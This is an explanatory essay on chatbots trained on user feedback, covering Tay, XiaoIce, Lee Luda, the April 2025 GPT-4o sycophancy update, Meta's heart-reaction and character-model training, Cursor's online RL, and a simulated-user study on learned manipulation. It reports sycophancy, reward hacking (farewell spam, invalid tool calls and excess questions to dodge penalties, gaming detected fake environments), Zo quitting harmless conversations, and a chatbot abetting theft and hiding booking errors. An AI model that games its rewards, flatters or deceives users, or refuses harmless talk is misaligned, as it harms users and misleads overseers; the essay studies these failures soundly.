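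Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, argue that Microsoft should have expected trouble even if it could not have predicted this attack. Developers of ordinary software test a fixed program, and if an error appears later, someone usually understands the code well enough to trace it. Software that learns from the public keeps changing after the tests, so its developers can't be confident about how it will behave. Miller and colleagues conclude that such software is always vulnerable in this way and that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse".

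They write that human monitoring in the first 24 hours would have kept all the offensive tweets from the public. It would also have denied the attackers an audience and kept them from seeing whether the attack was working. This would have required people to approve tweets before Tay posted them. Tay averaged 100 tweets a minute, so if each took ten seconds to check, about 17 reviewers working at once could have kept up. Microsoft could surely have afforded that for a day, or it could have made Tay slower. Checking would have worked whether Tay was repeating slogans or had learned them, so Microsoft didn't need to know in advance which would happen.

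However, checking what a chatbot posts doesn't remove harmful material it has stored. Miller and colleagues suggest that Tay might have resisted the attack if it had assessed the credibility of the people talking to it. They also prefer the design of Candid, a social media platform whose software learned to judge users' posts. It could learn from conversations, including unpleasant ones, without posting anything itself.

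Miller and colleagues' second case is Google Photos, which in 2015 labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. They describe the software as having learned labels from users, but they offer no evidence that users taught it this one. Poor training data before release would be enough to explain it. People easily blame the public for any failure of a system that learns, and the public may well accept the blame. When Neff and Nagy examined 1,000 tweets about Tay, the two main themes were that Tay was a victim of human nastiness and that it was a threat to humanity. The people expressing these views had no special knowledge of how Tay worked.

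Tay came back online on 30 March, a week after its launch. Microsoft said it had reactivated the chatbot inadvertently during testing (Fortune, 2016). According to Ethics Unwrapped, Tay posted a few drug-related tweets and then a loop of repetitive ones that reached more than 200,000 followers, before Microsoft shut it down again. Microsoft had failed to keep a withdrawn system offline, and there is no sign that users taught Tay to post these tweets.

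Microsoft's next English-language chatbot, Zo, ran on social networks from 2016 to 2019. It avoided politics and religion, and if a user kept raising them, it left the conversation with a line such as "im better than u bye". This made it harder for users to draw embarrassing replies from Zo, but it also ended harmless conversations on the same subjects.

### XiaoIce

Microsoft had launched Tay partly because XiaoIce, released in China in 2014, seemed so successful. Microsoft put XiaoIce's audience at about 40 million people, while Neff and Nagy give 20 million registered users. There is much less doubt that XiaoIce learned from its users than that Tay did. Yongdong Wang, who ran the Microsoft division responsible for XiaoIce, explained in Nautilus' *Your Next New Best Friend Might Be a Robot* (2016) that it looked for a similar past conversation. By then, 26% of the data in its core chat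 software came from its own conversations with people. Wang wrote that it had entered a "self-learning and self-growing loop" and was "only going to get better".

Neff and Nagy emphasize the contrast with Tay. Functionally similar code became an embarrassment on Twitter, which had a well-known culture of harassment, but by all accounts behaved better on Chinese networks, where conversations were less public. If they are right, a disaster like Tay's requires not only a chatbot that learns from users but also hostile users, and probably an audience for them to perform to.

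The comparison suggests this but can't prove it. The two chatbots differed in language and starting data, and XiaoIce had been running for nearly two years when Tay failed in a single day. A cruel reply in a private conversation may also never reach a journalist, whereas Tay posted its replies publicly.

Wang's measure of success is another reason for caution. Microsoft counted the turns in each conversation, and XiaoIce averaged 23, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 for an ordinary digital assistant. Wang took this as a sign of how well the chatbot communicated, but lonely users who had become dependent on it would also raise the average. Wang reported that conversations spiked close to midnight, "when people can feel most alone". The essay doesn't show that XiaoIce harmed anyone, but it also doesn't measure whether users were better off.

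XiaoIce eventually had a public scandal of its own. In August 2017 the internet company Tencent removed two chatbots from its messaging service QQ (Li and Jourdan, 2017, *Chinese chatbots apparently re-educated after political faux pas*). One was Turing Robot's BabyQ, a chatbot that had said it wasn't a huge fan of the Communist Party. The other was XiaoIce, under the name XiaoBing. When asked about its "China dream", a slogan of President Xi Jinping, it replied that its dream was to go to America (Darrow, 2017, *Uh Oh*).

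Most readers outside China would probably not consider this reply a failure. The public evidence also doesn't show that users planted it. The reply could have come from the web pages Microsoft used to build the system, or from a user who meant it sincerely. The incident illustrates that a chatbot built from large amounts of ordinary people's conversation will contain opinions its operator doesn't want to publish, even if nobody attacks it.

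### Lee Luda and SimSimi

People often mention the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda alongside Tay, although its case mainly concerns reused data. The start-up Scatter Lab released it in December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old student. The company withdrew it about three weeks later, after it made hostile remarks about lesbians and disabled people, and after users complained that its replies contained real people's personal details.

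In April 2021, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission announced that Scatter Lab had developed Luda using about 9.4 billion messages from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging service. The messages came from some 600,000 users of two of the company's other apps, including one that analysed couples' chats for signs of affection. Scatter Lab had not removed or encrypted names, phone numbers and addresses before using the messages. Luda chose its replies from about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties. The apps' privacy terms mentioned developing new services, but the commission found that this was not proper consent to build Luda. It imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, then about $93,000.

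Luda reused messages from people who had not been talking to it. Many of its own users tried to provoke it, but the existing messages could explain both its prejudices and the leaked details without anyone teaching it anything new. The case therefore provides little evidence about live learning. It is relevant to privacy, because a chatbot that answers with stored human sentences can reveal one person's private words to another. The evidence is also unusually good, since a regulator with legal powers established what the data was, whereas for Tay the public has only Microsoft's account.

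By contrast, the whole point of SimSimi, another South Korean chatbot, was for users to teach it. A user could enter a message and the reply SimSimi should give, and other people who sent a similar message might then receive that reply. In 2017 the company behind it suspended the service in Ireland after schools and police warned that children were using it for bullying. A child could type in a classmate's name and see the insults that others had attached to it.

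The cause is hardly in doubt here, because users entered the insults themselves. But SimSimi stored pairs of messages and replies, whereas a language model trained on ratings doesn't simply repeat what one user entered, so we can't infer from SimSimi how easily users would corrupt such a model. The case does show that a harmful lesson can do damage without spreading widely, since an insult seen only by one child's classmates may be enough.

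### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Unlike the cases above, OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT involved a modern language model trained on ordinary users' approval. It is the clearest public example of such training, and OpenAI found that the update had made the model much more sycophantic. Nobody had attacked the model, and the users whose ratings OpenAI used had mostly been saying whether they liked its answers.

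The new version flattered people, but flattery was not the worst of it. OpenAI wrote that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns involving mental health and emotional over-reliance. The whole episode took less than a week:

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
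| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Monitored early use and concluded by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable |
| Late Sunday 27 April | Changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with each conversation, to reduce the problem |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | Published a detailed account of its mistakes |

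Far more people could encounter this problem than talked to Tay. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from earlier that week, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. That implies an average of at least 71 million users a day, though OpenAI hasn't said how many received the sycophantic version or how many were harmed by it.

### How the signals combined

The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI defended the signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The company believed that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

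Adding a signal can have this effect even if the developer leaves the old one untouched, because what matters is each signal's share of the total. Suppose that the primary signal scores a plain answer one point above a flattering one, and that users' ratings score the flattering answer two points higher. If ratings make up a fifth of the total weight, the plain answer still leads:

$$0.8\times1-0.2\times2=0.4.$$

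Now suppose the developer makes a second change, which gives another fifth of the weight to a signal with the same bias. The plain answer's lead becomes

$$0.6\times1-0.4\times2=-0.2,$$

so training now favours flattery. Each change would have looked safe when tested alone. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published the real weights, but they show how harmless-looking changes can be harmful together. OpenAI's early assessment was similar. It had tested improvements involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial individually, and suspected that each had played a part once combined.

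User feedback was therefore at most a partial cause. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which makes feedback sound like the main problem. Its longer account, published about three days later, attributed the problem to several changes. The later account is probably more reliable because OpenAI had had more time to investigate, but it was still an early assessment.

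It's also unclear how new the practice was. The longer account describes ratings as an additional signal introduced in the update, and Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, was surprised that OpenAI apparently hadn't used them this way before, after collecting them for years. But the earlier statement describes teaching models with thumbs ratings as the company's general practice. Perhaps OpenAI had used ratings less directly in the past. If earlier versions had also learned from ratings, the sudden change in April would need another explanation, such as more weight on ratings.

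### Why the tests missed it

The model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, including those of its behaviour, but none of the tests it had to pass before release tracked sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were working on related problems such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but it had not yet made that work part of the release process. Its safety tests concentrated on malicious users, so they did not check whether the model was too nice to well-meaning ones.

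The A/B test had a different weakness. The small group who tried the new version seemed to like it, but OpenAI later admitted that the test lacked the right signals to reveal sycophancy in enough detail. In November 2025, Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in *The New York Times* that people in the test were also more likely to come back to this version each day. If so, approval and return visits both wrongly indicated that the update was a clear improvement.

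Expert testers inside OpenAI reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although the company hadn't explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI's decision to release the update was understandable. Only a few testers had doubts, and those were vague, while the results from real users were positive. A company that cancelled every update someone disliked would release very little. But the testers were judging whether the answers were good, and the user test measured only whether people liked them. Testing with more users would have measured their preferences more precisely without showing whether the answers were good. OpenAI has since said that it will let such doubts block a release.

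OpenAI had also expected the change to be fairly subtle, so it didn't announce it in advance, and its release notes gave too little detail. Users who noticed that ChatGPT's replies had become gushing therefore couldn't know what the company had changed.

### How strong the evidence is

There is strong evidence that the update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The behaviour appeared with the new version, and OpenAI reported that responses were more balanced after it restored the earlier one. But the company introduced all the changes together and reversed them together, so the rollback can't show which part of the update was responsible. To isolate the effect of user ratings, OpenAI would have to train the same update without them and compare the two models, and its account doesn't include such a comparison.

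OpenAI could see the training data and the reward signals, so its explanation deserves weight. It also admitted to overruling its own testers, which makes its account more credible because the admission reflects badly on the company. Still, no outsider has been able to check the explanation, and it is more comfortable for OpenAI to blame signals it can adjust than its decision to compete for users' approval.

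The episode also doesn't show effects compounding over several rounds, since OpenAI described the effect of only one update, which it withdrew within days. It does support the claim that a single batch update, trained partly on approval, can make a model noticeably worse.

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI and alleged that the company had designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependence. Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before the update, so the update can't have caused his death. The complaint is still relevant to whether earlier versions of GPT-4o were already too agreeable. If they were, user ratings added to an existing problem rather than starting it.

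OpenAI's first proposed remedy deserves some scepticism too. In its shorter statement, OpenAI said it was revising how it used feedback to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. This should help with answers that please people at first but annoy them a week later. But a chatbot that always takes people's side can also satisfy them for a long time. Rewarding later outcomes could also bring out the incentive, studied by Krueger and colleagues, to change users.

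### How fast and how often

Tay and ChatGPT show how little time an operator may have to respond. Tay became a public embarrassment in less than a day. OpenAI recognised its problem within about two days of completing the release, then needed another day to restore the old model for everyone. A company that reviewed ratings only after collecting them for a month would have been much too slow in either case. Both problems were also obvious. If the update had made ChatGPT's answers only slightly more flattering, as in the early rounds of the theoretical example, the update might have stayed in use.

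Nobody can work out from such cases how often learning from users goes wrong. That would require a count of all the updates that companies have trained on user data, including those that caused no trouble and those whose trouble nobody noticed. OpenAI withdrew one of its five major updates to GPT-4o, but that doesn't establish a failure rate of 20%, because the public doesn't know which of the five used ratings or how, and people only started counting because one failed.

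No reliable figure exists for the share of Tay's tweets that were offensive, even though Tay was the most public of these chatbots. IEEE Spectrum calls it "a troubling percentage" but gives no number, and a later count from the account would be too low because Microsoft deleted many of the worst tweets. Measuring a rate requires deciding beforehand what to count and recording harmless conversations too, as Meta did to some extent when it released BlenderBot 3 in 2022.

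## What companies measured when they trained on users' reactions

Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website in August 2022 and recorded the conversations of American adults who agreed to share them. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju et al., 2023) reports more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback. The data is still useful, though the chatbot is long outdated. Meta kept the dull conversations as well as the disastrous ones, so researchers could work out how often conversations went wrong. It also paid other people to check the users' ratings.

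Users could press thumbs-up or thumbs-down on any reply. Shuster and colleagues explain that a thumbs-down opened a menu of reasons, such as "off topic", "nonsensical" or "inappropriate". In the first 15 weeks, 31% of users rated something, but they rated fewer than one in twenty of the chatbot's messages. Likes and dislikes were about equally common.

### How far Meta could trust the ratings

For each reply in a sample, Xu and colleagues asked three crowdworkers whether it was good and took the majority's answer.

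| What the user did | Replies that crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|
| Pressed thumbs-up | 89.7% |
| Gave no rating | 82.5% |
| Pressed thumbs-down, "other" | 70.5% |
| Pressed thumbs-down, "nonsensical" | 53.2% |
| Pressed thumbs-down, "inappropriate" | 45.8% |
| Pressed thumbs-down, "off topic" | 38.4% |

Meta learned fairly little from a thumbs-up, because most replies were acceptable. It learned much more from a thumbs-down, but crowdworkers saw nothing wrong with nearly half of the replies that users had flagged as inappropriate. The users weren't necessarily mistaken, since crowdworkers also disagree with each other and a user may have had reasons that a stranger couldn't see. But a developer who trains a chatbot directly on thumbs-downs will discourage many replies that other people consider fine.

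Xu and colleagues found that about 30% of participants had adversarial conversations, which they defined as those in which an automatic safety classifier flagged more than 5% of the messages. They describe this threshold as "relatively arbitrary". The share also depended on publicity. Adversarial conversations were much rarer during a small advertising trial before the launch. After the press covered the chatbot, many people wanted to talk about divisive politics or Meta's chief executive.

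A thumbs-up from a hostile user was still a sign of a good reply, though a weaker one than a thumbs-up from other users. In adversarial conversations, crowdworkers judged 80.9% of liked replies good, compared with 76.6% of unrated ones. In other conversations, the figures were 91.7% and 84.8%. A developer who discarded all ratings from abusive users would therefore lose useful data. However, most of these users were probably trying to provoke the chatbot, and people trying to corrupt its training could do far more damage with the same rating buttons.

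### Turning the ratings into a better chatbot

Xu and colleagues first used the ratings to train reward models. A model trained only on about 94,000 user ratings matched crowdworkers' ratings on 80.7% of test messages, while one trained on about 23,000 crowdworker ratings matched them on 88.8%. The test favoured the second model because crowdworkers had also supplied the correct answers. Even so, the larger number of user ratings didn't make up for their lower quality or consistency. A model trained on both sources, after ratings from unreliable users were removed, reached 89.2%.

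The researchers then tried several ways to train a small version of the chatbot, and scored the results with a reward model that had learned from both kinds of rating and from safety datasets. The original chatbot scored 83.3%. Training it to imitate everything users had typed lowered the score to 79.0%, which is unsurprising because many users were rude. Training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gave only 85.1%, and made the replies less similar to ones that experts had written. Scores rose most when the reward model labelled every reply in the data, including the vast majority that nobody had rated, and the chatbot was trained on those labels. This gave 90.4%, or 94.5% after a second round, although a reward model tends to overrate a chatbot that it helped to train.

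Xu and colleagues therefore used human judges for the full-sized model, BlenderBot 3x, which they trained for three rounds. They trained it to imitate well-rated replies. For badly rated replies, training lowered the probability of each token relative to another token the model was likely to produce. After the first round, crowdworkers judged 6.0% of replies nonsensical, up from 4.6%. The researchers noticed that the reward model was missing repeated phrases and bad punctuation, and added rules to catch them. After the third round, crowdworkers judged 94.4% of replies good, compared with 85.3% for the original model.

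Real users also preferred the new model overall. In a live trial of 957 conversations, they liked 3.47% of the new model's messages and 2.12% of the old one's. They disliked slightly fewer of the new model's messages but flagged slightly more of them as nonsensical or repetitive, though the counts for those flags were small.

Training the small chatbot on predicted ratings did not make it safer, and in the most hostile conversations the share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the reward model mixed safety with many other qualities, and that some replies labelled good were still unsafe. They then added examples of how to decline hostile messages and when not to, which raised the share above 99%, as measured by their own classifier. The comparison of 94.4% with 85.3% doesn't cover this problem, because it used only 213 conversations that the researchers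 had chosen for being safe.

BlenderBot 3x is good evidence that a company can learn from an unruly public and end up with a better chatbot. But Meta did this by checking users' ratings against paid judgments, inspecting the errors between rounds and handling safety separately, rather than simply giving users more of what they liked.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Meta later trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to users' reactions, and randomly assigned users of its Meta AI chatbot to one of them (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). This comparison, which OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update lacks, makes the study the clearest measurement so far of how training on users' approval changes a deployed chatbot.

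Han and colleagues used the heart emoji, which users could add to a reply by holding a finger on it. About one message in a thousand received one. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. Giving hearts at a rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. People who already like a product probably give more hearts and are more likely to stay, so this correlation doesn't mean that earning hearts makes people stay.

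Meta trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of which had received heart reactions from users, to predict whether a reply would get one. When Meta applied it to ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts seen in live tests. But Meta had not trained any of those ten versions to earn hearts, so they had not learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

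Each version weighted a helpfulness reward at 0.7 and a safety reward at 0.3, both based on paid annotators' judgments. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Average helpfulness score | Unsafe replies to adversarial prompts | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
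| 0.3 | about 1,280 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight (95% confidence interval, under 1% to about 19%) and by 28% with the larger one (19% to 37%), so the smaller gain could be trivial. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every message as independent even though one user can leave many hearts.

The helpfulness score fell by 16% in the version with the largest weight on hearts. That percentage means little, since only differences between such scores matter. Under the standard formula for this kind of reward model, the gap of 0.25 means that people would prefer the original version's answer about 56% of the time. The loss is modest, but users would encounter it in ordinary conversations, whereas very few of them would ever have pressed the heart. Han and colleagues write that their models maintained helpfulness and safety,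 which is generous given these figures.

### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

The version with the largest weight on heart reactions began to overuse lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" In one of the paper's examples, a user greets the chatbot in the middle of a conversation and it replies that it was nice chatting. In another, it repeatedly says goodbye to a user who is typing gibberish.

People often gave hearts to close a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model learned to associate farewells with hearts, and nothing in its data showed that people were rewarding the conversation rather than the farewell. Once the chatbot was trained on the reward model's scores, it produced farewells whether or not there had been a good conversation.

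Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking, by which they mean absurd repetition, only in the version with the larger weight. But the version with the smaller weight also said "bye" nearly three times as often as the original, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. A chatbot that asks fewer questions and ends conversations a little early doesn't look broken, so a company could easily release it.

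Another problem was that the reward model gave low scores even to appropriate refusals, because users rarely give hearts to a chatbot that turns them down. Han and colleagues tried to remove the responsible examples with a safety classifier, but this barely helped. Perhaps the bias ran through the whole dataset rather than a few bad examples, since well-meaning people dislike refusals too. The researchers left the data largely unfiltered and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

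The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, so we can infer almost nothing about accuracy from a rise in hearts. Most visibly, replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Warmth is often welcome in these conversations, but they are also where a chatbot that says whatever earns affection could do the most harm.

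### Fifteen versions of Meta's AI characters

A third Meta project had engagement as its explicit goal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight of them after the public launch in July 2024 and compared each with the existing version in a seven-day test. Seven of the eight increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth (roughly how many days people used the characters) and 19.4% in depth (how much they used them, if they used them at all).

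Meta had millions of users' reactions to train on, but its main reward came from paid annotators who ranked replies by how engaging they were. Nie and colleagues had built models to predict whether a user would press thumbs-up or continue the conversation, and concluded that these models were unsuitable as direct rewards. People pressed thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common. This habit had also produced the goodbyes, and Nie and colleagues connect it to ChatGPT's sycophancy. Users also tended to skip the button after a clarifying question and press it after the final answer, so the model learned to rate long answers above clarifying questions. Romantic role-play and requests for images, for example, attract different mixes of ratings, so a model could predict ratings well from the kind of conversation alone, regardless of the quality of the reply. Meta used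 these predictions only to help choose training examples.

Paid annotators didn't prevent reward hacking either. The reward model rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, higher than the usual 50–65%, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from internal testers. In the live test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Version 12 had the highest win rate on users' conversations of the eight versions, and it was the only one that failed. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning, which is sensible, though the rule rests mainly on one failure.

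The project also found a feedback loop that can occur without a biased reward. Emoji use had risen sharply around versions 11 and 12, so the researchers removed all emojis from the reward model's input. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the model copying the style of earlier replies in the training prompts, which were real conversations and often contained replies full of emojis. Meta now cleans the prompts as well as checking the reward.

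A fixed reference model may not stop biases from compounding. Each version apparently started from Llama 3.1, Meta's general-purpose model, which should have limited how far a bias could build up in the weights. But the training data included conversations with recent versions, so a habit could still carry over from one version to the next.

Reward models also went out of date quickly. One that Meta trained on annotations up to late September 2024 agreed with annotators 72.5% of the time on the latest batch it had learned from, but only 57.2% of the time on the batch from mid-October. On live chats with annotators, its accuracy in October was 50.3%, no better than chance. Meta also trained two copies of a model, one with prompts from the latest version's conversations and the other with older prompts, and the first had 10.6% more engagement depth. Results like these give a company a strong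 commercial reason to update faster.

### A new version every five hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has gone much further in this direction. Its models write code for working programmers, who show what they think of it by keeping or deleting it. That makes success easier to measure than it is in conversation.

The company began with Tab, a feature that suggests the next edit as a person types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simple example. Suppose that the model should show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

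$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25,$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 25%. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, but the principle is the same. The system handled more than 400 million requests a day, and the company could release a checkpoint and collect data for the next step within two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, that works out at about 1% more accepted suggestions and far fewer useless interruptions.

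*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar method for Composer, Cursor's agent that edits files and runs commands. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current checkpoint, converts users' responses into rewards, updates all the weights and tests the result. If the tests show no significant decline, it releases the new checkpoint. The cycle takes about five hours. These are still batch updates, since Cursor tests each one before release, but they come so quickly that few people could study one version before the next arrives.

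A live comparison for Composer 1.5 showed small improvements. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor didn't publish the underlying rates, the number of users or any margin of error, so it's hard to judge how reliable the first two changes are.

Composer also learned two ways to cheat. One was to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Composer has to call a tool in the correct format to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. The arithmetic works as it did for Tab. If success earned 1, failure earned −1 and a discarded example counted as zero, an invalid call would be the better choice whenever the chance of success was below half. Cursor had deliberately made doing nothing worth zero for Tab, but had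 done so by accident for Composer. It fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

Composer's second, subtler trick was to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Good programmers also ask questions when instructions are unclear, but nothing in the reward discouraged Composer from asking too many, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

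Neither Composer nor Meta's chatbot learned when a question is useful. Composer asked too many because a clarifying question let it avoid a penalty. Meta's chatbot, which was trained on heart reactions, asked too few because asking one meant giving up a chance to say something that people reward.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live users gives a model more to exploit, because every step from data collection to reward can contain a mistake. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with, because real users complain when the model doesn't do what they need, whereas a model that cheats in a simulated task just gets a higher score. They therefore consider each attempt at reward hacking "essentially" a bug report.

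Models do sometimes cheat on simulated tasks. Federico Cassano, who led research on a later version of Composer, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes detect that it's in a fake environment and then tries tricks to get a better reward. Cursor has also reported unexpected reward hacking in the artificial coding tasks it used to train Composer 2.5. Training on real work removes the difference between training and use that makes such tricks possible.

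But Cursor's examples are weak support for the claim about users. The company caught the needless questions "through monitoring", meaning its staff were watching how often Composer edited code. Jackson and colleagues don't say who discovered the broken tool calls. In both cases the model learned to avoid bad scores even with real users, and the problem ended when engineers rewrote the reward.

The argument also depends on a large assumption, that the reward captures what users want. Jackson and colleagues write that if it truly does, a higher reward means a better model. That is close to true by definition, but reward hacking happens when it doesn't. Live users help only if their displeasure reaches the company in a form it measures.

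Meta's live tests caught one failure and missed another. Version 12 of the AI characters got a misleadingly high score from the reward model, but users used it less, so the live test exposed the problem within a week. The chatbot that kept saying goodbye did well in its live test, where users gave it 28% more hearts, and Han and colleagues discovered the odd farewells by reading its replies. The test missed this failure because it improved the measured user reactions, as flattery did in OpenAI's test of the GPT-4o update.

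Users can notice some harms more easily than others. A programmer will notice immediately if Composer fails to open a file, but may not notice that it has introduced a security flaw. The flawed code will then count as an edit that stayed in place, which is one of the results Cursor reported as an improvement. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a bug may take a week to surface. By then, Cursor could have released more than 30 further checkpoints, some of them trained on the apparent success.

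Cursor's argument holds only if the person who gives the rating is also the one harmed, and recognises the harm. Someone who asks a chatbot to help write a cruel message may be delighted with the result, but the recipient cannot rate it. Programmers mostly want code that works, so their reactions are a reasonable guide to whether Composer is useful. But a lonely person who wants constant reassurance may reward a companion chatbot for the behaviour that makes the loneliness worse. The argument is therefore strongest for quick, visible mistakes in practical work, and weakest for the emotional conversations in which Meta's chatbot gained the most hearts.

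### What a week-long test can miss

These tests commonly last seven days. Meta used that length for the AI characters, and still used it for a different assistant in a study published in September 2026 by Li, Nath and colleagues, *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*. The researchers wanted to predict the results of live tests without running them, so they trained a classifier to estimate whether a user would come back within six hours. Its scores alone were poor predictors of engagement over a week, and predicted the wrong direction in 31 of 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. The researchers then calibrated the predictions against past live tests, and the resulting system made no such errors in the same comparisons.

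The classifier may have failed more because of its own flaws than because of the six-hour window. Still, if a sign of satisfaction one afternoon can be misleading about the rest of the week, there is little reason to assume that a good week predicts a good year. The calibrated system doesn't solve this problem, because Meta calibrated it against engagement over seven days.

Meta's prediction system may even add to the risk. Meta uses it to choose among training checkpoints and to tune system prompts before live tests, which have limited capacity. In the simulations by Krueger and colleagues, selecting among a large population of models brought out the incentive to change users. Live tests limit that kind of selection because each one takes a week and needs real people. Predictions let a company screen many more candidates for engagement. Li and colleagues present the system as a way to decide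 what to test, with live experiments still deciding what to release, but those experiments also measure engagement.

Some harmful conversations score well on this measure. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined chat logs from people who had often exchanged huge numbers of messages with chatbots, in some cases tens of thousands within months. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long, on average, as it did after other messages. Conversations also tended to continue longer after the chatbot misrepresented its sentience. These correlations don't show that the messages kept people talking, since people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to send and receive them. But a company that rewarded long conversations would also reward conversations like these, and its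 weekly results would improve.

Companies also decide which results the public sees. Meta released the BlenderBot conversations, so outsiders can check that work, but they can't check the work on hearts, AI characters or Composer. Han and colleagues removed the numbers from their chart of earlier live tests. The companies had at least partly fixed most of the failures reported in these papers, as one would expect when staff need their employer's permission to publish. The papers are still unusually frank, since a company that wanted only good publicity would hardly have mentioned the goodbyes.

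A company could measure slow harm by leaving a random group of users on an old version for a year, then comparing their sleep, friendships and work with everyone else's. This would be expensive, and many people would reasonably refuse to answer questions about these things. Simulating users would be cheaper, and it lets researchers decide in advance what would be good for the simulated users and check whether the chatbot provides it.

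## Experiments with simulated users: manipulation learned from approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot trained on the approval of simulated users, some of whom liked answers that would harm them. A second language model played the users, so the researchers could decide in advance what each one would reward without harming anyone. The chatbot, Meta's small Llama-3-8B-Instruct model, had already been through safety training and almost always behaved well at the start. By the end of training, it was encouraging theft and drug use and telling users that failed bookings had gone through.

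### The training loop

In each round, the chatbot first talked with simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written about 128,000 opening situations, and no training run used the same one twice. The second language model then read each conversation from the user's point of view and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. They trained the chatbot on these examples with KTO, the method for single ratings, and started the next round with the updated model.

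Because the highest- and lowest-rated replies in each batch got the labels, the loop always had something to reinforce. Even if all 160 replies in a batch were responsible, the ten that users liked most still counted as thumbs-up, and those were probably the ones with the least lecturing. The next round started from a slightly more indulgent chatbot. This may be why the method worked so well against the model's safety training, even though it found new behaviour only by random sampling. In early experiments, a method that simply imitated the best-rated conversations gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably, so KTO itself doesn't seem to be the cause.

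### What the chatbot learned

Williams and colleagues built four settings. In the first version of the experiment, every user gave feedback that rewarded bad behaviour. A revised version of the paper, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), includes the average ratings before and after training:

| Setting | What the simulated users liked | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish | 4.3 | 8.6 |
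| Booking help | Not hearing about errors | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| Advice on risky acts | Feeling good, including after taking the risk | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Political questions | Agreement with their ideology | 6.8 | 9.6 |

In therapy conversations, simulated users described a temptation and hoped for permission to give in to it. One, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction, was thinking of taking medicine from work and selling it. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her on how to keep anyone from noticing.

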